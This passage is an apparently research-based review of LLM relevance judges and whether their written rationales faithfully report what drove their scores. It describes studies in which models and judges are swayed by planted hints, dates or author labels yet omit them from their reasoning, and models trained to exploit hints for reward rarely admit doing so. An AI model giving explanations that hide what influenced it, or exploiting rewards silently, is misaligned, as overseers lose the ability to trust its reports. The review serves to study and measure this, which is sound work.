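When Alaofi and colleagues read some of the wrong labels, they noticed that the passages often contained the query's words but no useful answer. To test whether the words alone could mislead a model, they generated a passage of 100 random words for each of 53 queries and inserted the query. With the number-only prompt, GPT-4 gave the top grade to about 14 of the 53 passages (about 26%).

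GPT-4 made this mistake less often with both of the other prompts. One of them forbids written reasoning, so GPT-4 evidently could avoid the mistake without writing a reason. The number-only prompt did well on ordinary agreement with human labels, so that measure did little to reveal the problem.

They also inserted queries into real passages that both the model and the human assessors had graded 0. Models judged these passages relevant more often than the random words, but usually graded them only 1. GPT-4o did better than most of the models on both tests, especially the one with random words.

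*On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using the same models and prompts, tested the pattern on unaltered passages. Passages that GPT-4o wrongly called relevant contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 71% for those it rightly rejected. The difference was statistically significant for all nine models. The study also found that LLM labels may favour traditional search systems, such as those that match words, over neural ones.

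Saha and colleagues found a weaker link. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on irrelevant Wikipedia articles that search systems had ranked highly, and it wrongly accepted about 70% of them. The rank correlation between its probability of "relevant" and the article's word-matching score (BM25) was only 0.26 to 0.28. They take this as evidence against the earlier finding, but their test is less direct than inserting query words into the text. Highly ranked articles probably all share many words with the query, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation.

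Yu and colleagues went further and tested the query's words separately from its answer. They added one sentence to the beginning of passages that both people and the model had graded 0. The table shows what they added for the query "do goldfish grow" and how their four small models tended to respond across all queries.

| Added sentence | Usual grades |
|---|---|
| A true answer that avoids the query's words by calling goldfish "orange cyprinids" | Mostly 1 or 2 |
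| A sentence that mentions "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of word grouping | Mostly 0 from Qwen, but about as high as for a true answer from Gemma |
| The query itself | Mostly 3 from Gemma, much lower from Qwen and Mistral |

They treat the lack of 3s for true answers as a failure to recognise relevance. Under the TREC definitions, though, an answer surrounded by irrelevant text deserves a 2, so only the 1s are clear mistakes. Gemma's 3s for a repeated query are much worse, because nothing in the passage supports them. The models made fewer errors of this kind when they compared two passages, preferring the worse one in both orders for only 4% to 10% of pairs.

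More recent models still tend to overrate passages. *NormasTCU* (2026) found that LLM assessors tended to give higher grades than people did on a Brazilian Portuguese dataset. DeepSeek 3.2 had the smallest bias of the models tested, and GPT-5 mini had a stronger one.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a written reason on hallucinated judgements. Yu and colleagues used versions of the UMBRELA prompt and left reasoning prompts to future work. A proper test would need two prompts that differ only in whether they request a reason.

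### Checking the evidence that models select

Saha and colleagues came closer to checking the reasons themselves. They used Wikipedia articles from INEX, a series of retrieval evaluations. In 2009 and 2010, INEX assessors had highlighted all and only the text in each article that met the need behind a query. This gave 10,329 pairs of queries and relevant articles, covering 120 queries.

The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini to extract the relevant text from each article. The prompt included six worked examples, and they tried three sets, with short, medium-length and long articles. They compared the models' selections with the human highlights. Precision is the share of the selected text that people had highlighted, and recall is the share of the highlighted text that the model selected.

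The table shows the range of results across the three sets of examples, averaged over articles.

| Model | Collection | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2009 | 51–56% | 61–71% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2009 | 58–62% | 67–81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2010 | 46–52% | 60–70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2010 | 53–61% | 70–84% |

On average, people had not highlighted 38% to 54% of the text that the models selected as relevant. Recall was higher partly because the models selected so much. With one set of examples, Llama selected more than half of the article in 81% of cases from 2009. A model that selected the whole article would have perfect recall, but its selection would not explain why the article was relevant.

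The models made up very little of this text. In 70% of GPT-4.1 mini's selections from the 2009 articles, fewer than 10 characters had no match in the article, and in 89% fewer than 100 did. These figures may somewhat understate the made-up text, because the matching method allows gaps, so a paraphrase can match letters scattered through a long article. Still, most of the errors seem to have been real text that people did not consider relevant. Checking that a quotation appears in the passage would therefore catch made-up freezing advice but miss an accurate quotation of the refrigerator sentence used as evidence about freezing.

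Precision tended to be lower when only a small part of a long article was relevant, which is when a searcher would most want help finding it. It was also lower when the relevant text was scattered. With one set of examples, GPT-4.1 mini's precision on the 2009 articles was 62% when people had highlighted a single stretch of text and 50% when they had highlighted several.

Saha and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps with hard cases. They gave GPT-4o mini, which they describe as focused on reasoning, articles on which two other models had very low precision. Its precision was 15% to 25%, compared with less than 8% for the other two. But they had chosen these articles because the other models failed on them, so almost any third model would probably have looked better. GPT-4o mini also doesn't write a reasoning trace before it answers. Its precision on the hard 2009 articles rose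 from 25% to 34% when they chose examples from articles with only a small share of relevant text.

Their only finding about step-by-step prompts comes from a preliminary analysis, in which detailed prompts of this kind led models to paraphrase the article instead of copying from it. This makes the evidence harder to check.

The case for asking for reasons also depends on whether a model reports finding no support. GPT-4.1 mini sometimes replied that there was no relevant information. For the 2009 articles, it did so in 19 to 340 of 4,858 cases, depending on the examples. Human assessors had found relevant text in all of these articles, so most of these replies were probably wrong. The researchers did not ask for highlights from irrelevant articles, so the results don't show how often a model would correctly find nothing to highlight.

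Agreement with human highlights measures correctness, not faithfulness. In this study, the selected text could not have produced the relevance label, because the researchers obtained the two with separate prompts. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 mini called 39% of the relevant 2009 articles irrelevant, but it declined to select text from at most 7% of the relevant articles. So for at least 32% of them, it selected text as relevant from an article it had called irrelevant. The extraction prompt is written as if every article contains relevant text, and the model usually selected some.

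### People who give reasons and people who read them

Researchers asked human assessors for reasons well before they used LLMs. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues required crowd workers to give a rationale each time they rated the relevance of a web page. They collected more than 10,000 judgements, and experienced workers took almost no extra time. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, a later article on the same approach, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues report that rationales made the judgements more reliable and more transparent.

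This gives some support for asking LLMs to justify their ratings too, but the benefit may not carry over. A crowd worker who would otherwise guess probably has to read the page to justify a rating. An LLM processes the whole passage anyway, and it can generate a convincing reason for a wrong label as easily as a sound reason for a right one.

An LLM's reasons can also help people correct its mistakes, provided that people don't simply accept its answer. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* tested how NIST assessors responded to labels from an LLM-based tool, UMBRELA, but not how they responded to reasons. UMBRELA first discarded every passage it had graded 0. Assessors then judged the remaining passages, seeing UMBRELA's grades for 30 queries but not for 29 others.

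The model had graded all of these passages at least 1. Assessors who saw its grades gave a 0 to about 24% of the passages, compared with about 28% for those who did not, so seeing the grades didn't stop them from disagreeing. The small difference could reflect some deference to the model or the different queries. Assessors could not recover relevant passages that the model had discarded in either case, and the researchers found no clear benefit from either form of LLM assistance.

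People followed the model much more closely in *The LLM Effect* (2024), where experts annotated transcripts instead of judging relevance. Their average agreement with an LLM was 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. The researchers concluded that the suggestions had anchored the experts' decisions. An LLM evaluated against these influenced annotations also looks more accurate than it is.

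A rationale could make this deference better or worse. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) calls for research on how assessors' performance changes when they see an LLM's rationale or chain of thought. Its example is an assessor deciding whether "diabetes" is relevant to the topic "child trafficking". The connection isn't obvious, and an LLM might supply background knowledge that the assessor lacks, but that same lack of knowledge would make it hard for the assessor to notice if the LLM had made the connection up. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could show one group of assessors a mix of right and wrong labels, show another group the same labels with rationales, and compare how many wrong labels each group corrects.

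## Do rationales admit what swayed the score?

Rationales often omit what swayed the score. When an irrelevant label changes which of two answers an LLM judge prefers, the judge's rationale usually doesn't mention the label. For relevance scores, researchers have found that invented dates change how LLMs rank passages, but they don't seem to have checked whether the rationales mention the dates.

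### The cue test

The test has three steps:

1. Give the model a task and record its answer.
2. Add or change one detail that should not matter (the cue), keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer changes.
3. If it does, check whether the rationale mentions the cue.

Suppose a model gives the rice passage a 1. With "Published on: 2025/01/01" in front of the passage, the model gives it a 2 and the reason "The passage has clear storage advice for cooked rice." The storage advice may explain why the passage got any credit, but it was there both times, so it can't explain why the score rose. If repeated runs on the same input give the same score, the date must have raised it, and the rationale doesn't mention the date.

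Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't judge faithfulness by reading a rationale. The cue test avoids this problem because the experimenter planted one of the causes and can check whether the rationale mentions it, but the test covers only that cause. A rationale that mentions the date could still leave out the effect of the passage's length, so passing the test doesn't show that a rationale is faithful.

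### From biased prompts to reasoning models

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chain-of-thought prompting in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step reasoning did not mention them.

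Later work by Matton and colleagues shows how large such an effect can be. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of their examples, in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. In 100 trials, it preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. In its explanations, it cited traits or skills in more than 80% of trials and age in more than 60%, but never gender.

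*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to models that write a reasoning trace, adding six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

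Young ran a similar test on 12 open models and found that they acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that changed their answers. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the influential hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own previous answer.

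Young also searched the reasoning traces and visible answers for words related to the hints. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the traces and 28.6% of the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select an answer, not to explain it, so there may often have been no reason to mention the hint in the answer. Even so, anyone who sees only the final text will miss many of the references to hints that appear in the traces.

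Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, still follow simple hints, often without saying so. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) reports that all eleven models tested followed such hints more often than chance would explain.

### Labels on answers and stories

The models in these experiments were answering questions, but two studies from one research group tested LLMs as judges. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using labels that gave the source or date of each text. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education.

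The judges chose the better of two texts and gave a brief reason. For each kind of label, they compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. In the date test, the researchers labeled one text as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, then swapped the labels and asked the judges again.

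They calculated the verdict shift rate by comparing how often the judge chose the first text under the two arrangements:

Verdict shift rate = P(first chosen | first new, second old) − P(first chosen | first old, second new)

GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72 of 100 pairs when it had the new label and in 42 when it had the old one, a shift of 30 percentage points. Both papers also describe this figure as the share of verdicts that flip, but it is only the minimum share, because any changes towards the older text would cancel out changes towards the newer one. Even a shift of zero could result from equal numbers of changes in both directions.

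The cue acknowledgement rate is the share of reasons that explicitly mention the label, averaged over the two arrangements. The table gives some of the results for dates.

| Judge | Texts | Verdict shift rate | Cue acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ELI5 | 30% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ELI5 | 37% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | 32% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | LitBench | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | LitBench | 29% | 5% |
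| Claude 3 Haiku | LitBench | 71% | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choice of story depended heavily on the date, but none of its reasons mentioned it. Qwen3-235B's reasons often mentioned the date when it judged factual answers and rarely when it judged stories, although the date affected its verdicts about equally in both tasks. A cue that appears in a judge's reasons for one task may therefore be missing from its reasons for another, even if it affects the verdict in both. GPT-4o's figures for dates are identical in the two papers, so they count as one piece of evidence.

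Education had the largest effect of any label. On LitBench, Qwen3-235B's shift towards the supposedly educated author was 74%, but only 13% of its reasons mentioned education. On ELI5, GPT-4o favoured experts over unknown sources by 18 points, but its reasons never mentioned the source. Gender and ethnicity had small effects that did not consistently favour one group.

Labels don't affect every kind of judgement. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested whether people and LLMs judged logical fallacies differently when a label attributed the argument to a human, an AI or both. The LLMs' judgements stayed stable across the labels.

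### What the judges were asked to explain

Both judge studies used a prompt that asked for the selected response first and the reason second, so their results apply most directly to rationales written after the score. The tests on reasoning models suggest that reversing the order would not solve the problem, because those models often did not mention a hint even though they reasoned before answering. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a stricter protocol that makes judges settle the evidence before stating a preference.

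The prompt also told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, then asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better". That question is about the two texts rather than what influenced the judge, so "It was written in 2025" would be a strange answer even from a judge that could accurately report the date's influence. Prompts for relevance scores usually ask a similar question, which is why the passage is relevant. The judge studies therefore fairly test rationales as people normally request them, but they don't show what a judge would say if asked whether the date had affected its choice.

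Some of the labels may also be somewhat relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date than one from 2025, so a judge that knows little about the subject could reasonably prefer the newer one. That would excuse the changed verdict, but not a rationale that mentions only clarity. Choosing a story because its author is supposedly educated is harder to defend.

The acknowledgement rate covers all the reasons, not just those for verdicts that changed, whereas the Anthropic study counted only answers that a hint had changed. A rate of 0% means that none of the changed verdicts came with an acknowledgement. A rate of 57% is harder to interpret, because the mentions could all be in reasons for verdicts that the label didn't affect.

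A mention also doesn't prove that the label influenced the verdict. On ELI5, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but its verdict shift rate was only −3%. Marioriyad and colleagues treat a high acknowledgement rate as a sign of transparency, but a reason that cites a label with no effect on the verdict is unfaithful in the opposite way to one that omits an influential label.

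### Dates on search results

*Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this on relevance itself. The researchers put invented publication dates in front of passages from the 2021 and 2022 TREC data. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which are now several generations old.

In the pairwise test, a model chose the more relevant of two passages that human assessors had graded equally. The researchers then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. Llama 3 8B reversed its choice in 25% of cases on average, Llama 3 70B in 21%, Qwen2.5-7B in 12% and Qwen2.5-72B in 9%.

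In the listwise test, each model reranked 100 passages for every query. Fang and colleagues then gave the last passage a date of 2025 and each passage above it a date one year earlier, down to 1926 for the top passage. When the model reranked this dated list, the average date of the top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years more recent, depending on the model and dataset, and one passage moved 95 places.

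The listwise result is weaker evidence of a preference for new content than it looks. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling that brought in other passages would have made the top ten newer, even if the model had ignored the dates. Reranking a list a second time can reshuffle it anyway. The pairwise test avoids this problem but has no control in which both passages carry the same date. Some of its reversals may have come simply from adding text, especially when the two passages were almost equally good.

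Neither test could show whether a rationale would mention the date, because the listwise instructions were to give no explanation and the pairwise instructions were to answer with a single letter. Studies of other irrelevant features have the same gap. Yu and colleagues found that passage length affects relevance grades, and Alaofi and colleagues found the same for planted query words, but these experiments measured only the grades. No published study of relevance scoring seems to test both the effect of a cue and whether the rationale mentions it.

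Such a study would not be hard to run. Researchers could take queries where dates don't matter, such as whether cooked rice can be frozen, and have an LLM grade the same document and explain the grade, once with an old date and once with a new one. Repeating the same date would show how often grades change by chance. Where the grade changed, they would check whether the rationale mentions the date. They would run the test both with the rationale before the score and with it after. Until someone does this, the best guess is that relevance rationales also leave out many influences, but the rate could be quite different from the rate for essays or stories.

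### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute the conclusion researchers usually draw from cue tests. They argue that a rationale has to compress the network's computation, so one that omits the hint may still accurately report other parts of the reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result with three small models answering multiple-choice questions. Unlike the judges in the two studies above, these models reasoned before answering. In every setting, at least 80% of the rationales for changed answers did not acknowledge the hint. They then gave three kinds of evidence that many of these rationales were not simply unfaithful.

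Many of the same rationales counted as faithful in tests that alter the rationale or remove what the model knows about a step in it. In some models, more than half of them did.

They also sampled 128 responses to each question, to see whether a model that left out the hint once would mention it another time. Their measure, faithful@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k rationales acknowledges the hint. If n responses gave the hinted answer and c of those acknowledged the hint, then

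faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, faithful@16 was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B, though below 0.5 for the other two small models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness.

The third kind of evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers gave a model the original question without the hint, along with reasoning it had written after seeing the hint but without mentioning it. When the omitted hint was the professor hint, all three small models became more likely to choose the hinted answer, so the reasoning had some effect on the answer and was not just a justification added afterwards.

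The sampling result is less impressive than it sounds, because faithful@k can never fall as k rises. Suppose 40 responses give the hinted answer and only 4 of them acknowledge the hint. Faithful@1 is then 0.10, but faithful@16 is 0.88. A model that fails to acknowledge the hint nine times out of ten would therefore get nearly the same score as Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava reply that chance alone would not explain why the measure rose sharply for the professor's opinion but stayed almost flat for hints in the form of metadata or black squares. But chance would explain this difference if models mention some hints occasionally and others almost never. Also, someone checking a relevance score usually has only one rationale to examine, rather than the sixteen that faithful@16 requires.

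The experiment with transplanted reasoning is stronger. It shows that a rationale can affect the answer without mentioning the hint, but the hint had also affected the rationale. In one of the paper's examples, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be kept clear, which led to the hinted answer. A reader would learn the last step in the model's reasoning, but not why it adopted such an odd interpretation. This defence also doesn't work for a judge that gives its verdict first, since a reason written afterwards can't have carried the label's influence to the verdict.

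A cue test establishes that the answer differed when the hint was present and that the reasoning did not mention the hint. This does not prove that the model chose its answer first and invented the reasoning later, a stronger claim that *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) separates from the cue test's result.

Luo and colleagues accept the distinction between the two kinds of failure but treat both as unfaithful. They call an explanation sound if everything it cites affected the answer, and complete if it cites everything that affected the answer. In the earlier example, the reason "The passage has clear storage advice for cooked rice" could be sound, because the score might fall if someone deleted the advice. But it is incomplete because it omits the date, which raised the score.

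This seems the better way to describe the results, because the omitted cue changed the verdict. How much the omission matters depends on why someone wants the rationale. A reader who only wants to know whether the passage supports the grade can check the storage advice and ignore the date, but the missing date is what matters to someone checking whether a search engine favours new pages.

Luo and colleagues suggest preventing hidden influences instead of trying to get models to report them. A second model lists the pieces of information in the prompt and checks which ones the explanation cites as reasons. It then removes the rest, and the first model answers again from the shortened prompt. If the rationale for the rice passage doesn't cite the date as a reason, the first model has to score the passage again without the date.

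They tested this on questions containing a user's opinion about the answer. Before the change, Qwen3.5-9B's explanations acknowledged the opinion in 22.5% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and Gemma 4 12B's did so in 12.0%. After they removed uncredited information, the correlation between how much each piece of information affected the answers and how often the explanations credited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma.

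The method depends on the second model correctly identifying what the explanation credits, and it takes several calls. For a known cue such as a publication date, deleting the date before scoring is simpler, at least when the query doesn't depend on it. The method would not help much with passage length, which can't be removed.

### What counts as a mention

Even researchers who agree about omission can get different results from the same rationales, depending on how they detect acknowledgements. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the 10,276 cases from *Lie to Me* in which a hint had changed the answer. A search for telltale phrases found acknowledgements of the hint in 74.4% of the traces. Adding a panel of three LLMs to check the traces without such phrases raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint served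 as a reason for the answer, found acknowledgements in 69.7%.

The disagreement was much larger for some hints. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the search and panel together found acknowledgements in 97.3% of the traces, while Claude found them in 53.9%. Cohen's kappa between the two methods was only 0.06. The choice of classifier also changed the model rankings, with Qwen3.5-27B placing first of 12 by one method and seventh by the other.

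In one of Young's examples, a model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and writes that it also arrives at B. The phrase-search classifier counts this as acknowledging the hint. The Claude classifier does not, because the trace presents the analysis as the reason and the professor's opinion as incidental. The stricter reading is more useful for a cue test, because the model had chosen a different answer without the hint, yet the trace implies that the hint made no difference.

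Young had no human labels to show which classifier was most accurate. Zaman and Srivastava compared their classifier with human labels on 100 rationales. It classified 80% of them correctly, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. To check whether these errors explained their results, they repeated two of their tests on rationales containing no words from the hint and found much the same pattern.

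The judge studies don't describe how they detected acknowledgements, so their middling rates are hard to interpret. Qwen3-235B's 57% on ELI5 might be much lower under a rule that counted only reasons that gave the date as a basis for the choice. The zeros are more reliable, since *The Silent Judge* reports that none of the reasons mentioned the labels, and a stricter definition could not lower that figure.

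## Does the score depend on the rationale?

The score sometimes depends on the rationale, but how much varies by task and model. LLMs often give the same answer to easy questions when most of their written reasoning is missing, but cutting or altering the reasoning often changes their answers to hard ones. In the most relevant test on search, a reranker's reasoning trace improved the ranking only slightly more than repeating the question did. Even when an answer depends on a rationale, the rationale may leave out the real reason for the answer.

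### Four ways to edit a rationale

When a model writes its rationale first, the score s comes from p(s | x, r), where x is the prompt and r is the rationale. To test whether the score depends on r, researchers keep x fixed, edit r, and check whether the score changes.

Suppose a model gives the rice passage a score of 1 after writing, "The passage says how long cooked rice keeps in a refrigerator. It does not mention freezing." The table shows four possible edits.

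| Edit | Edited rationale | What a different score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | "The passage says how long cooked rice keeps in a refrigerator." | The model had not settled on a score before the second sentence |
| Insert an error | "The passage says how long cooked rice keeps in a refrigerator. It recommends freezing." | The model uses what the rationale says about freezing |
| Replace it with filler | "... ... ..." | The words matter, not just the extra computation that more tokens allow |
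| Paraphrase it | "The passage gives a storage time for refrigerated rice and leaves out freezing." | The exact wording affects the score |

If paraphrasing the rationale changes the score, the rationale is less useful as an explanation. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so something other than the meaning changed the score.

If none of the edits changes the score, the model probably based it on the passage alone, though that doesn't make the rationale unfaithful.

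### The first results

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried all four edits on a 175-billion-parameter chat model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning short after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer each time. They also had another model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, then had the original model continue from there.

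The table gives their results for five of the sets. A sensitivity score is 0 if the edited reasoning always leads to the original answer, and higher if it often leads to a different one.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Sensitivity to cutting | Sensitivity to errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
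| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the model's answer to more than 60% of the algebra questions but to fewer than 10% of the questions in either science set. On the logic questions, it hardly affected accuracy, yet the answers depended on it quite heavily. The effect of reasoning on accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the answers depend on it. Reasoning makes many pointwise rerankers less accurate, but their scores may still depend on it. Switching off a reranker's reasoning, the most severe way to truncate it, did change the scores.

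As in Wei and colleagues' experiment, replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy over answering directly. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so the exact wording did not seem to carry useful information of its own. On most tasks, the answers of larger and more capable models depended less on the written reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its reasoning when it can't do the task without it. If so, a strong model would probably give the rice passage the same grade whatever its rationale said, because the judgement is easy. The rationale would affect the grade more for a query that requires several inferences.

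### The line that states the answer

A rationale often ends by stating the answer, and this can distort the tests. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models worked solutions to GSM8K maths problems, with errors inserted into the final third. The errors lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia deleted only the line that stated the final answer and inserted errors again, accuracy fell by just 4 points, from 96% to 92%.

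In another test, the reasoning steps were correct but the last line gave a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the last line in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate was 30% for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and about 1% for Qwen2.5-32B.

The small models mostly copied the stated answer. But Garcia found that when these models wrote their own solutions, they settled fewer than 5% of the answers early. A model may therefore need the steps to reach an answer but still ignore them when it reads a finished solution.

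The same thing could happen with a relevance rationale that ends "so the grade is 1". If someone changes the 1 to a 3 and the model then gives a 3, the score depends on the text, but only because the model copied the number. A fair test has to delete the grade from the rationale first. Garcia also recommends checking how often the model gets the answer from the question alone, since errors in the reasoning won't affect a model that doesn't need it.

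### Guiding an answer or narrating it

Cutting the reasoning short shows whether the answer changes, but a model can also become more or less sure of the same answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tracked this after each step of the reasoning. They recorded

c_i = P(final answer | prompt, first i steps)

where the final answer is the one the model gives at the end. If the probability of a 1 for the rice passage goes from 0.90 to 0.91 to 0.92, the rationale looks like narration. If it goes from 0.30 to 0.45 to 0.95, the rationale seems to be guiding the score.

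They tested eight models on commonsense, law-school admission and graduate science questions, and compared each model's answer before and after it reasoned.

| Kind of model | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat models | 25% |
| Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning | 24% |
| Smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning | 65% |

For the chat models, the probability mostly stayed flat, except on hard questions. For the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it rose clearly, often with a jump at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take the jump as a sign that the model needed the whole chain. Garcia's results suggest that the probability may instead have jumped because the last step stated the answer.

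Rank1 and several other rerankers were also trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so their scores may depend on the trace more than a general-purpose model's grades do. The study did not test relevance scoring, however.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also combined this measure with cue tests. They added a suggested answer to the prompt, then looked at cases where the model switched to it. In two of the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, rationales that never acknowledged the suggestion often still raised the probability of the suggested answer step by step. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, that probability was high from the start and stayed there even when the rationale openly credited the suggestion, so a rationale can give the real reason for an answer without influencing it. The main limit of testing for dependence is therefore that it doesn't show whether the rationale gives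 the real reason.

A model's initial preference can also shape a rationale that then guides the answer. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how strongly three small models favoured an answer before they reasoned. Their main analysis used Mistral-7B on commonsense questions. When the model strongly favoured an answer, its rationale tended to be shorter and to support one option, with less about why the others were wrong. The rationale was also more likely to support the answer the model had initially favoured. If that answer was wrong, reasoning rarely corrected it.

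These are correlations, and some can be explained by obvious answers needing less argument. But that doesn't explain the persistence of confident mistakes as well. A model that already leans towards a 2 for the rice passage may write about its storage advice, while one that leans towards a 1 may write about the missing freezing instructions. Editing either rationale could change the score, even though the model's initial leaning largely determined what it wrote.

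### Which steps matter

A long reasoning trace may contain some steps that matter and others that don't. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted one step at a time, cut off everything after it, and measured the loss of confidence in the right answer. They define confidence as

LD = (highest logit of a correct answer − highest logit of any other token) / S

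where S is the typical spread of the model's logits, which makes different models comparable. The loss is

NLDD = 100 × (LD with clean reasoning − LD with corrupted reasoning) / |LD with clean reasoning|

NLDD is 75 if confidence falls from 4 to 1, 0 if the edit doesn't change confidence, and −25 if confidence rises from 4 to 5.

| Model | Logic puzzles | Maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 |
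| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −52.5 | 61.5 |

All three models solved at least 99% of the logic puzzles with clean reasoning, but they depended on that reasoning to very different degrees. Gemma became more confident when the reasoning was corrupted. Ye and colleagues conclude that its reasoning was a justification added after the fact, but a model that ignored its reasoning would score close to 0. Gemma's score of −52.5 means that its reasoning had an unhelpful effect. Ye and colleagues also cut off the steps after the error, so the shorter text may have made Gemma more confident, rather than the error itself.

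They report that a step's influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and then decays, but their own figures vary more than this. The peak came at step 5 of 8 for DeepSeek-Coder on maths, and at the last step for two of the three models on logic puzzles, so there was no later step at which influence could decay. They also acknowledge that cutting the chain mixes two effects, because a step can seem unimportant when the steps before it were already enough. Garcia's findings would also lead us to expect a late peak, since late steps are more likely to contain the answer.

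A two-sentence relevance rationale is too short for the influence of its steps to decay much. The pattern matters more for rerankers that write hundreds of tokens, because a reader might waste time on steps that had no influence on the score.

### How a model learns to skip its own steps

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained very small models on arithmetic modulo 97 to study how this kind of disconnect can arise (*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*). In one example, the problem 2 × 9 − 19 leads to the step 18 − 19 and then the answer 96, which is equivalent to −1 modulo 97.

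To test such a model, they replaced the 18 with a random number, such as 50. A model that follows its written step then answers 50 − 19 = 31, while one that works directly from the problem still answers 96. Without the replacement, both write the same text, so reading it can't distinguish them.

The models followed their written steps when few of the steps in the training data were wrong, but above a certain error rate they learned to write a step and then ignore it. A reranker might do the same if its training traces often disagree with the human labels, although a relevance judgement is much less clear-cut than a subtraction.

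### Replacing a reranker's trace

The most detailed evidence from search comes from Re3Rank, which scores passages by the attention they receive from the tokens of a reasoning trace. Yan and colleagues kept the trained 4-billion-parameter scorer fixed and replaced the trace with other text. The table shows recall at 3, the share of relevant candidate passages that ranked in the top three, averaged over nine question-answering datasets.

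| Text from which the system measured attention | Recall at 3 |
|---|---|
| Full trace | 76.7 |
| No trace, only the question in its usual place | 72.2 |
| The question, moved to where the trace normally goes | 75.3 |
| The question, repeated to the length of the trace | 75.6 |
| A neutral sentence about looking through the passages, repeated | 74.5 |
| A summary of the trace's evidence, repeated | 75.9 |
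| The trace without its word-for-word excerpts from passages | 76.7 |
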